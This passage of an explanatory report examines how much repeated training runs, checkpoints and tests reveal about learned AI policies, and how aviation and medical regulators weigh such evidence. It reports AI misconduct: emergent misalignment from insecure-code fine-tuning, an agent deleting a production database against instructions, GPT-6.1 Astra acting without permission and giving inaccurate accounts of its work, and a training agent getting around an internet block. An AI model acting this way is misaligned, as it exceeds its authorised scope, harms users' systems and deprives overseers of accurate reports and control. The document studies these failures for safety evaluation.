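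Another language model rated the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully acceptable. The table shows how many points lower each model scored after insecure code than after secure code. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
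| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven models did not show the effect. A developer who trained Llama-3.1-70B only with the first seed would have found no significant harm. But the asterisks make the seeds look more different than they were. Llama's 0.99 has no asterisk, while Qwen3-235B's nearly equal 1.02 has one.

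The second seed also produced the larger effect in all five models. If the seeds were interchangeable, the same seed would produce the larger effect in all five by chance about one time in 16. Perhaps the seed controlled something all the models shared, such as the order of the training examples. Two seeds are too few to tell, and far too few to estimate how often such training goes wrong.

### Eight successes in a row

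Studies of language-model agents more often measure how much one trained model's results vary across repeated attempts at the same task. They use two scores that are easy to confuse. *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits a programmer who can generate eight solutions and keep one that works. *pass^k*, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is more useful to an airline whose agent has to handle the same kind of refund correctly for eight customers.

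If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight, but has only a 43% chance of succeeding every time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). For a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need a success rate of 98.7%, and for 100 in a row, it would need 99.9%.

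These figures hold only if every task is equally hard for the agent. An agent that always fails the same tasks and always completes the rest, like the first computer-use agent described earlier, has a pass^k equal to its average success rate. A tester therefore has to repeat each task to measure pass^k.

Too few repeats also give a misleading answer. Suppose an agent succeeds on nine of ten attempts at a task. Putting 0.9 into the formula gives a 43% chance that eight attempts all succeed. But if the tester picks eight of the ten attempts at random, they are all successes only 20% of the time, because four in five selections include the one failure. The second method gives the right answer on average over many repetitions of the test, while the first tends to be too optimistic.

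### How reliable were 14 finished models?

In a February 2026 study, Rabanser and colleagues examine variation between attempts as part of a broader reliability profile, which has twelve measures across the four dimensions introduced earlier.

| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Accuracy retained when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
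| Predictability | Confidence that matches the success rate; higher confidence in successes than in failures; a score that combines the two |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; mildness of the violations that occur |

Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.75. The combined measure of predictability is the *Brier score*, which here is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result. A failure at 90% confidence gives a squared gap of 0.81, compared with 0.36 at 60% confidence.

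The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint, so they leave this score out of the overall average.

The formula given earlier for scoring consistent outcomes, (2p − 1)², gives a higher score for nine successes in ten than for five. The February preprint has a different formula, which divides the variance of the results by p(1 − p). With five attempts, that ratio is 1.25 for every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five score the same as two. Read literally, this formula only distinguishes tasks where all five attempts had the same result from tasks where they didn't.

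Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, on tasks from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

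Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as GPU rounding and changes in server load. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were.

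Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The order matters if, for example, an agent charges a customer before checking that the item is in stock and is then interrupted. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same family. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their attempts vary more.

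Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Newer models' confidence matched their average success rate more closely than older models' did. On GAIA, however, most newer models were worse at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures. An operator who wants a person to check the doubtful answers needs confidence that differs between successes and failures, because confidence that is only right on average doesn't show which answers to check.

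Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Each agent attempted 26 tasks five times under normal conditions, for a total of only 130 attempts, so a violation that happens once in 1,000 attempts would usually not have appeared.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that such tests could have exposed the weaknesses behind three well-known failures. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025 despite instructions not to make such changes. In another, OpenAI's Operator spent $31.43 on groceries without asking its user to confirm. In the third, a New York City chatbot gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. Their claim is plausible, but matching a test to a failure is easier after the failure has happened.

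The study has other limits. It used a single *scaffold* (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and a language model judged the violations. A product that runs at a higher temperature may be less consistent than the results suggest. All the figures describe repeated attempts by finished models, not repeated training.

### Repeating the training on a smaller scale

The obvious substitute for a second full run is to train small models many times. Mendi and Bent ran their experiments on a single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, and three seeds were enough to expose an erratic result. A developer could use such small runs to discard an unstable reward before spending money on a large model. Some findings also carry over between sizes. The settings that *DyJR* uses for its 4-billion-parameter model worked on a 1.7-billion-parameter model too, raising average accuracy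 from 17.3% to 19.5%, although this was a single run.

But small models may not have the problem the developer is worried about. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, only models with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned with both seeds, and size correlated with the strength of the effect (r = 0.67). A developer who tested the insecure-code training on ten small models could have found nothing wrong and then made the large one misaligned. Models that started out better aligned also deteriorated more, so tests on a rough trial model may underestimate the effect on a polished product.

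A developer can instead keep the large model and repeat only the last stage of training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect advice in several fields, with three seeds for each dataset. Only the incorrect advice produced broad misalignment. The paper also reports that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. The last stage is therefore worth repeating, because it can make a model much safer or much less safe.

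The limitation is that all the repeats inherit the same earlier training. The variation between full runs has two parts:

total variance = variance from the earlier stages + average variance from the last stage

Repeating only the last stage of training measures the variation from that stage, and for only one starting model. To separate it from the variation that earlier training introduces, researchers have to repeat both stages, as D'Amour and colleagues did when they trained five copies of BERT and adapted each one 20 times. Researchers can afford this for BERT but not for a frontier model. For a customer who fine-tunes a purchased model, though, the earlier stages are fixed, so repeating the last stage measures exactly the variation the customer faces.

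### What checkpoints and altered weights can show

Saved checkpoints take little effort to examine and can show when a problem began. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code with the first seed, the model had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment. Its alignment then deteriorated sharply. Across seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment had learned 93% of the task on average. In five of the seven, a developer could have avoided the problem by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of what the model had learned.

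The right time to stop training depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last aligned checkpoint was at step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other, when the second run had learned only 75% of the task. A developer who stopped the second run at step 24 because that worked in the first would have deployed a misaligned model. Developers therefore have to test checkpoints from the run they will use.

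The tests also have to be demanding. A checkpoint counted as safe here if it was not significantly worse than a model trained on secure code, so more checkpoints would have passed a smaller test. When Schreiber and Goldstein tried prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained model, so stopping early had apparently only hidden the problem. Stopping early had removed the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose early checkpoint did about as well as the version trained on secure code.

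Checkpoints also can't replace separate runs, because they share the same initial weights and history. If that history gave the model a fault from the beginning, every checkpoint will have it.

Another approach is to make small changes to the trained model's weights and test the altered copies. This test is realistic for language models because companies often compress them to make them cheaper to run, so users may not get exactly the policy the developer trained. Wang and colleagues point out that such changes do little harm when a model answers a single question. But in a long task, one wrong action near the start can ruin everything that follows, which helps explain why the agents in their tests were so fragile.

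Their remedy is to add noise during training by multiplying signals inside the network by random factors close to 1, with less noise where the policy is most sensitive. They report that the resulting agents train more stably and keep more of their performance when someone compresses or disturbs the network. The theory behind the method guarantees that an update improves at least 95% of the disturbed copies of the network only if the average improvement is about 4.4 times its standard deviation across those copies, which is a demanding standard.

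Good results on altered copies support compressing the model, but they are weak evidence about another training run, which would start from different weights and could produce a quite different policy. A hundred altered copies of one model all come from one run, so they can't be used to estimate the share of runs that are defective, which the Bayesian argument for looking at other runs requires.

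### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer with only one candidate model can still choose not to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to complete complex tasks in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex with little human help. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays a Reuters report, OpenAI confirmed the decision without giving a new date.

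OpenAI paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

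Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model completed complex tasks better than its predecessor and was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is done. Jain described a trade-off between pushing through obstacles and staying within limits. A ranking by completed tasks would probably have favoured release. OpenAI instead treated staying within scope as a requirement, so better performance could not make up for failing to meet it. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating safety the same way.

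The previous version's record would have been a poor guide. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra states that the model handled harmful requests in agentic settings more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model was also more likely to stay within its authorised scope in OpenAI's evaluations. The next version then fell short on scope. Results can also depend on who designs the test. According to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations.

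None of this indicates how much OpenAI's training runs vary, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra are successive versions, which may differ in data, rewards and settings as well as random seed. The regression could have come from training that rewarded persistence too strongly, or from something else. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause. To show that chance was responsible, OpenAI would have to repeat the same training with different seeds and find the regression in some runs but not others.

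The decision was also separate from an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint notes that OpenAI said this was a different model. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

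OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The company said the model followed users' directions more closely when producing documents and beat a rival model on a benchmark of professional work. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests because the model had reached higher risk levels.

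The most useful evidence for a customer would be GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the scope tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, first with the added safeguards on and then with them off. Better documents are not evidence that the model asks before it acts, and filters can prevent harm without changing what the model would attempt.

Those tests would need many attempts, because a popular language model acts far more often than a campus robot. If a robot fails once in 10,000 trips and makes 100 trips a day, its operator can expect a failure about every three months. A language model with the same failure rate that handles a million tasks a day will fail about 100 times a day.

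## How do regulators and engineers weigh training evidence before deployment?

Regulators have to decide what evidence to demand from every developer, and aviation has one of the most detailed lists of such evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published it in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2). The paper shows companies what EASA is likely to expect when they apply for approval. It isn't law, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

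### Evidence about the recipe, the run and the finished model

EASA's objectives about learning have numbers beginning with LM. In six of them, EASA asks for the kinds of evidence a robot buyer would want.

| Objective | What the applicant provides | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| LM-05 | A record of the training results, including the training curves | The training run |
| LM-06 | The effect of any later pruning or quantization | The finished model |
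| LM-07-SL | Evidence that the training process is reproducible | The recipe |
| LM-11 | An analysis of the learning algorithm's stability | The recipe |
| LM-12 | Tests of how the model responds to disturbances such as sensor noise | The finished model |
| LM-13 | Tests in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog, and on inputs designed to fool the model | The finished model |

The "SL" in LM-07-SL stands for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with correct answers attached. EASA connects reproducibility with *variance*, which is how much the trained model changes when the training data change. A very flexible model can fit chance patterns in one data set, so a fresh sample would produce a different model. Engineers can measure this by dividing the data into ten parts and training ten models, each with a different part left out. If the models' error rates range from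 2% to 9%, the result depends heavily on which data the engineers collected.

LM-11 comes closer to addressing consistency across runs. EASA lists several possible sources of instability, including wrong labels, the tuning of settings and the model's random initialisation, which depends on the seed. But the objective doesn't specify how many runs to make or how much they may differ. EASA expects applicants to choose their own stability measures and set acceptable levels in advance, depending on the use. An applicant could offer three matching runs, but even if all three are clean, the failure rate could be as high as 63%. It would be sensible for EASA and the applicant to agree on the number of runs before training starts.

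In LM-12, "stability" instead means how little the finished model's output changes when its inputs are slightly disturbed. A model could pass this test even if nine others trained the same way would fail. EASA asks for both kinds of evidence, and the objectives contain no rule for offsetting a bad result on one with a good result on another.

Applicants also have to confirm that the system cannot learn in service. EASA's guidance does not cover systems that can, so the agency will not accept them at this stage, and any approval applies to a frozen model.

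### Two kinds of guarantee

Objective LM-04 asks for a limit on the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's error rate in development and its error rate in operation. EASA writes the guarantee as

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

G is the gap, ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. This probability is taken over all the training data sets of the same size that the engineers might have collected. With δ = 0.05, the formula means that at least 95% of those data sets would produce a model with an acceptable gap. The guarantee describes the training procedure, so even a conventional regulator's guarantee can depend on models that are never deployed.

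Such guarantees are hard to get for neural networks. One formula that EASA cites is

G < √{[d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)] / N}

where N is the number of training examples and d measures how flexible the family of models is. If d is one million, ten million examples guarantee only that the gap is below 55 percentage points. Getting it below one point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that these limits are often too loose for large networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

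The alternative is to test the finished model on fresh data, where its flexibility doesn't matter. For independent test cases, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number needed:

n = ln(k/δ) / (2ε²)

Testing one model on about 15,000 cases gives 95% confidence that its true error rate is no more than one percentage point above its measured rate. If the applicant tests ten models on the same data and keeps the best, that guarantee requires about 26,500 cases, because each extra model is another chance for a lucky score.

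*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, deals with this problem by sending a single trained model to the final test. Engineers first compare candidates on separate validation data. The report allows tests of several models, but only under careful control, because otherwise the guarantee may not hold. EASA adds that engineers may need a new test set if a bad result leads them to change the data or the training settings.

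### What aviation rules leave out

The severity of a possible failure determines how much assurance an aircraft component needs. The scale runs from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. In Issue 02, EASA initially accepts supervised learning only at level C or lower, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, only at level D. These limits apply no matter how many of a component's training runs match. EASA explains that nobody has enough experience with the guidance yet, and that some of the hardest objectives still have no accepted way to show compliance.

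Issue 02 defines reinforcement learning but leaves the details to a later update, so an applicant with a learned agent would have to adapt the objectives above before relying on them. A reinforcement learner has no fixed data set to divide into ten parts. The nearest equivalent would be to repeat the training with new seeds and different simulated conditions.

EASA has since moved towards formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents the proposal as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

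EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning to its guidance in the proposed Issue 03 of its *Concept Paper*. Issue 03 also covers Level 3 systems, which may operate with no human present. EASA opened the proposal for comment until 12 August 2026 and still had to consolidate the text after the consultation.

The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also unfinished. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, has been preparing it since 2019. According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised models that don't learn in service, at level C or below. For ground-based air traffic software, which has its own scales, the draft goes one level higher than EASA's Issue 02. Reinforcement learning won't be covered until a second issue.

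The committee had about 1,800 comments to address after its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The page gives June 2027 as the target for a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

The committee's slides treat a deployed model as ordinary software, which is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". This is close to the view that only the chosen policy matters. That view is reasonable when deciding whether to trust one frozen model, but the committee still controls how that model is produced, through requirements for data, training and performance.

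EASA also started research, funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme, into how companies could meet its objectives. Its MLEAP project, which published its final report in May 2024, studied ways to verify the stability of both learning algorithms and trained models, with drone collision avoidance as one of its test cases. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

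### Approving the changes in advance

For medical software, by contrast, a manufacturer can get approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for specified future changes together with the device itself. It does this through a *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. Under the FDA's guidance on these plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

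The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against acceptance criteria and release the update. An update that follows the plan doesn't need a new application. If an update fails the tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. The device must also keep its intended use, so a manufacturer can't use a plan to turn a program that reads chest scans into one that prescribes drugs.

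EASA's Issue 02 deals with evidence for one frozen model, whereas the FDA's plan also covers models that haven't been trained yet. The training recipe's track record therefore matters more under the FDA's plan, and failed updates are a useful part of that record.

For example, a regulator may think a training recipe is equally likely to produce defective models in 30% of runs or in 1%. The acceptance test has 1,000 cases, and a defective model makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 cases on average. If the first retrained model passes, the chance that it is defective is 6.3%. If the first fails and the manufacturer trains another with the same recipe that passes, the chance that the second is defective is 13.1%, because the failure raised the probability that the recipe is the worse one from 50% to 97%. A regulator who saw only the successful test would estimate the risk at 6.3%, about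 half the correct figure.

### A qualification process for learned agents

Engineers who work with reinforcement learning have begun to write their own procedures. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about machine learning, and demonstrates the adapted method on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding.

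*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed, seven-step process funded by the US Army. The steps cover, in order, requirements, simulation, reward design, training, evaluation, comparison of the trained agents, and use. Engineers repeat the middle steps for each algorithm they consider.

One example is a drone that carries a package through a forest. In normal conditions, it kept its minimum distance from obstacles on every flight. Its success rate fell to 90% with a new type of obstacle and to 55% in heavy wind. After the team added wind to the training, the success rate in wind rose to 95%.

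Even if each of those two figures came from only 20 flights, chance would be unlikely to produce such a rise (p ≈ 0.008). This would show that the second policy handles wind better than the first. To show that adding wind to the training reliably produces such policies, the team would need to repeat both versions of the training with several seeds. None of the seven steps includes this, and comparing one agent per algorithm has the same weakness. Even larger comparisons can mislead. Henderson and colleagues' two groups of five runs looked like different algorithms, though both used TRPO.

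The process finds hazards with a method described more fully in *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026). The method builds on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which studies accidents as failures of control instead of chains of broken parts. In a conventional drone, an analyst can examine the navigation and motor control separately. A neural network that turns sensor readings directly into actions has no such parts, so the method divides the mission into phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing.

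For each phase, the analyst asks which actions would be unsafe, such as failing to brake, braking too late, or making a turn that would have been right somewhere else. The team then disturbs the drone in simulation, with wind of up to 40 miles per hour, sensor delays of up to five frames, fog, sluggish motors and other disturbances. Five settings for each of seven disturbances make 78,125 combinations. Testing each one only ten times would take 781,250 flights, so the method concentrates on critical regions.

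The analysis produces limits on where the drone may fly and changes to its training. If landing is poor in wind, for example, the engineers can keep the drone on the ground above a certain wind speed, retrain it with more wind, or both. Retraining creates a new policy, so the engineers repeat the tests of each phase, because the drone could have learned to handle wind while losing some of its skill at avoiding trees. Senczyszyn and colleagues say that the method can't give formal guarantees for arbitrary neural networks.

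The US Department of Defense (2025) explains in a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems why a final test alone is rarely enough. Models can react strongly to small changes in input, their output depends on the training data in complicated ways, and developers change them often, so it is harder to generalise from particular tests. The guidebook recommends involving testers early in development, when they can still see how the model is built.

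### A sepsis policy that nobody could safely test

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often causes a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but it is hard to judge how much to give and when. Researchers have therefore trained policies on past patients' records to recommend doses.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) investigated how much a learned treatment policy depends on the way researchers build it. They used a form of deep Q-learning and varied the patient data, the network that summarised a patient's history, the length of each time step, the reward and the random seed. These choices could significantly change the learned policy, so Lu and colleagues advise caution in interpreting its recommendations.

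Researchers could easily evaluate a doubtful game-playing policy by letting it play, but trying a doubtful treatment policy on patients would be unethical. Old records contain only the results of treatments that doctors chose, so researchers often estimate how a new policy would have done by giving more weight to patients whose doctors chose the treatments the policy would have chosen.

Few patients remain if a policy is evaluated only on those whose doctors made the same decisions it would have made. If a policy matches the doctors on 60% of decisions and makes one every four hours for three days, it matches all 18 decisions for about one patient in 10,000 (0.6¹⁸ ≈ 0.0001). A hospital database with 20,000 patients would contain about two such patients. With hourly decisions, there would almost certainly be none. Some methods use partial matches or a model of the patient, but they need extra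 assumptions.

The other training runs are therefore much more useful here than for a campus robot. If two policies trained with different seeds recommend very different doses for the same patient, either the dose hardly matters or at least one of them is wrong. It may be impossible to tell which from the records, but the hospital at least learns where not to rely on the policy.

### How GT Sophy's developers chose a policy

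GT Sophy is an agent that Sony trained to race in the video game *Gran Turismo*. In October 2021 it beat a team of leading human players by 104 points to 52. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the policies kept changing after training had levelled off. A later checkpoint might be slightly better at overtaking and slightly worse in a particular bend.

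The developers chose among the saved policies in several rounds. They first raced each policy against other agents and used measures such as lap times and collisions to narrow the field. They then tested the remaining policies in prepared scenarios, including race starts and driving in another car's slipstream. A committee reviewed the scores, plots and videos, and picked the policies that seemed most competitive and best behaved. These raced each other in a tournament, and the finalists raced professional test drivers, whose opinions counted in the final decision.

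So the committee considered collisions, likely penalties and how the car felt to race against, as well as speed. How the car felt to race against is hard to put into a reward because the rules of fair racing leave room for judgement. This is good evidence that a sensible choice can require more than ranking policies by return. It is weaker evidence that other training runs need studying, because crashes in a game injure nobody and the developers could test each candidate as often as they liked.

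Learned controllers now work outside simulators too. In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a race in Abu Dhabi. Its neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, sent commands directly to the motors. A drone team can practise on real hardware and accept some broken propellers, so its situation is closer to Sony's than to a hospital's.

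Air traffic control allows much less practice. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case based on the UK's Project Bluebird, researchers train an agent in a digital copy of the airspace around London. They keep the policy fixed during a trial, and the agent has no direct contact with pilots. Both restrictions limit what could go wrong even if the agent is imperfect.

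### How the kinds of evidence trade off

Four considerations explain most of the differences between these cases: how severe the harm could be, how much direct testing is possible, whether the developer will retrain the policy, and whether an independent safeguard limits the damage. Regulators already recognise them in some form. EASA allocates assurance levels by severity and treats mitigating the remaining risk as a separate part of its framework. A report on the website of ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, has sections on tolerance of failure, changes over time and automated supervision. But these sources give no common scale for weighing the four, so the weights below combine published principles with judgement.

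| Consideration | Effect on the evidence needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Worse harm requires stronger evidence of every kind | EASA's limits; how much stronger is a judgement |
| Possible direct testing | The less testing is possible, the more other training runs matter | Littlewood and Strigini's argument about prior evidence |
| Retraining | Frequent retraining makes the recipe's record more valuable | The FDA's plans; the weight is a judgement |
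| Independent safeguard | A good safeguard reduces what the policy has to prove | EASA's risk mitigation; the calculation below is an inference |

The first, second and fourth fit into one rough formula. After n tests without a dangerous error, the policy's error rate could still be about 3/n. If a safeguard catches a share c of those errors, and the highest acceptable rate of harm is h per episode, the number of clean tests needed is

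n ≈ 3(1 − c) / h

If the developer can run that many realistic tests, direct evidence from them can be enough to decide whether to deploy. If it can run only a small fraction of them, it needs other grounds for confidence, such as a well-inspected set of training runs, a formal proof or tighter limits on use. The tests must be repeated each time a policy is retrained from scratch, so training four new policies a year quadruples the annual cost of testing.

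The formula treats severity as a limit instead of another score to average with speed or profit. OpenAI applied the same principle when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite the model's better performance. The formula also depends heavily on c. If a safeguard that supposedly catches 99% of errors catches only 90%, the developer needs ten times as many tests.

### Would the money be better spent on testing?

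Repeated training is expensive, and money spent on it can't go towards testing the policy that people will use. This objection to repeated training is strongest when the buyer has a good method for finding defects, because the chosen policy is the obvious one to inspect first.

A buyer who doesn't know how often a training recipe produces a defective policy might start by giving the chosen policy a 50% chance of being defective. If the policy then passes a targeted search that finds a defect 80% of the time when one exists, that chance falls to 17%. With $50,000 left, the buyer could run 50,000 ordinary test episodes at $1 each or train and inspect ten more policies at $5,000 each.

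If all ten policies pass the same search, the chance that the chosen one is defective falls to 2.3%. Whether 50,000 clean episodes would do better depends on how often a defective policy fails. If it fails about once in 23,000 episodes, the two options are equally good. The objection is right, and the buyer should run the tests, if failures are more frequent than that, but the other policies provide more information if failures are rarer.

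Repeating the same search on the chosen policy tends to miss the same faults. Searching the other policies adds evidence about the training recipe, but it can't reveal a fault that the search misses in all of them.

The choice depends heavily on the price of another training run. If a run costs the whole $50,000, the buyer gets only one more policy, and a pass lowers the risk from 17% to 11%. Ordinary testing is then better for any defect that causes a failure more often than about once in 110,000 episodes. For a frontier language model, another full run may be unaffordable, so the objection usually holds.

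It also assumes that the extra runs have no other use. Sony's developers needed many candidates to get a good driver, and a robot vendor may need them for the same reason. If the vendor retrains next year, what the buyer learned about the training recipe will still apply.

### A warehouse robot

In an illustrative example, a warehouse uses 100 robots that each make 100 trips a day, and its managers will accept at most one serious injury in 100 million trips, or about one every 27 years. Without a safeguard, they would need about 300 million trips with no serious injury as direct evidence that the robots meet this limit, which would take the whole fleet about 82 years.

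The managers then add a laser scanner that cuts the motor's power when a person gets too close, regardless of the policy's output. If the scanner catches 99.9% of dangerous approaches, the policy needs only 300,000 clean trips, which the fleet can complete in a month. The managers can run these trips in the real warehouse because the scanner protects people during them. They have to count every emergency stop as a failure of the policy, or they would miss what the robot had failed to learn.

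The scanner's 99.9% figure also needs evidence, which takes about 3,000 staged approaches without a miss, with different clothing, speeds and angles. The scanner's failures must also be independent of the policy's. If shiny packaging confuses both the scanner and the robot's cameras, they may fail together, and the month of trips no longer supports the claim.

Consistency across runs should get little weight in approving the first robot, because direct testing can provide most of the evidence. It becomes more important if the warehouse changes its layout every three months and the vendor retrains each time. A month of testing for each new policy would add up to four months a year, which would be hard to accept. A change plan modelled on the FDA's could set a shorter test for each new policy, provided that the vendor had inspected perhaps 30 policies from the same training recipe and reported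 every failure. The figure of 30 is a judgement, based on the 29 clean runs needed to rule out a 10% failure rate.

### A drug-dosing system

The case for a system that recommends vasopressor doses is weaker in nearly every respect. If the hospital accepts one serious injury in 100,000 patients and has no safeguard, it needs about 300,000 patients without a dangerous error. The pump can refuse doses above a fixed limit, but that doesn't help a patient who gets too little. If half the dangerous errors are underdoses and the limit catches 90% of the overdoses, it catches only 45% of all dangerous errors. The hospital still needs about 165,000 patients, which would take 165 years at 1,000 a year.

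A doctor who approves each dose adds a second safeguard. If doctors catch 90% of the errors that would get past the pump, the required trial shrinks to 16,500 patients, which is still very large. Doctors who come to trust the system may also check it less carefully, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did with their navigation system.

Evidence from other training runs should therefore carry much more weight here than in the warehouse. The developer could train 30 policies on the same records, compare their recommendations for each type of patient, and let the system advise only where they largely agree, leaving the doctor to decide the other cases without a recommendation. The comparison should vary defensible design choices as well as the seed, because Lu and colleagues found that the reward and the length of the time step also mattered.

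All 30 policies could agree and still be wrong. In hospital records, the sickest patients tend to get the most vasopressors and die most often. If the data don't capture how sick they were, every policy could learn that vasopressors are harmful and recommend too little. Training another 30 would repeat the mistake. To find it, the developer needs doctors to review the recommendations and, eventually, a controlled trial. The trial should start with patients for whom the recommended dose is close to what the doctor would have given.
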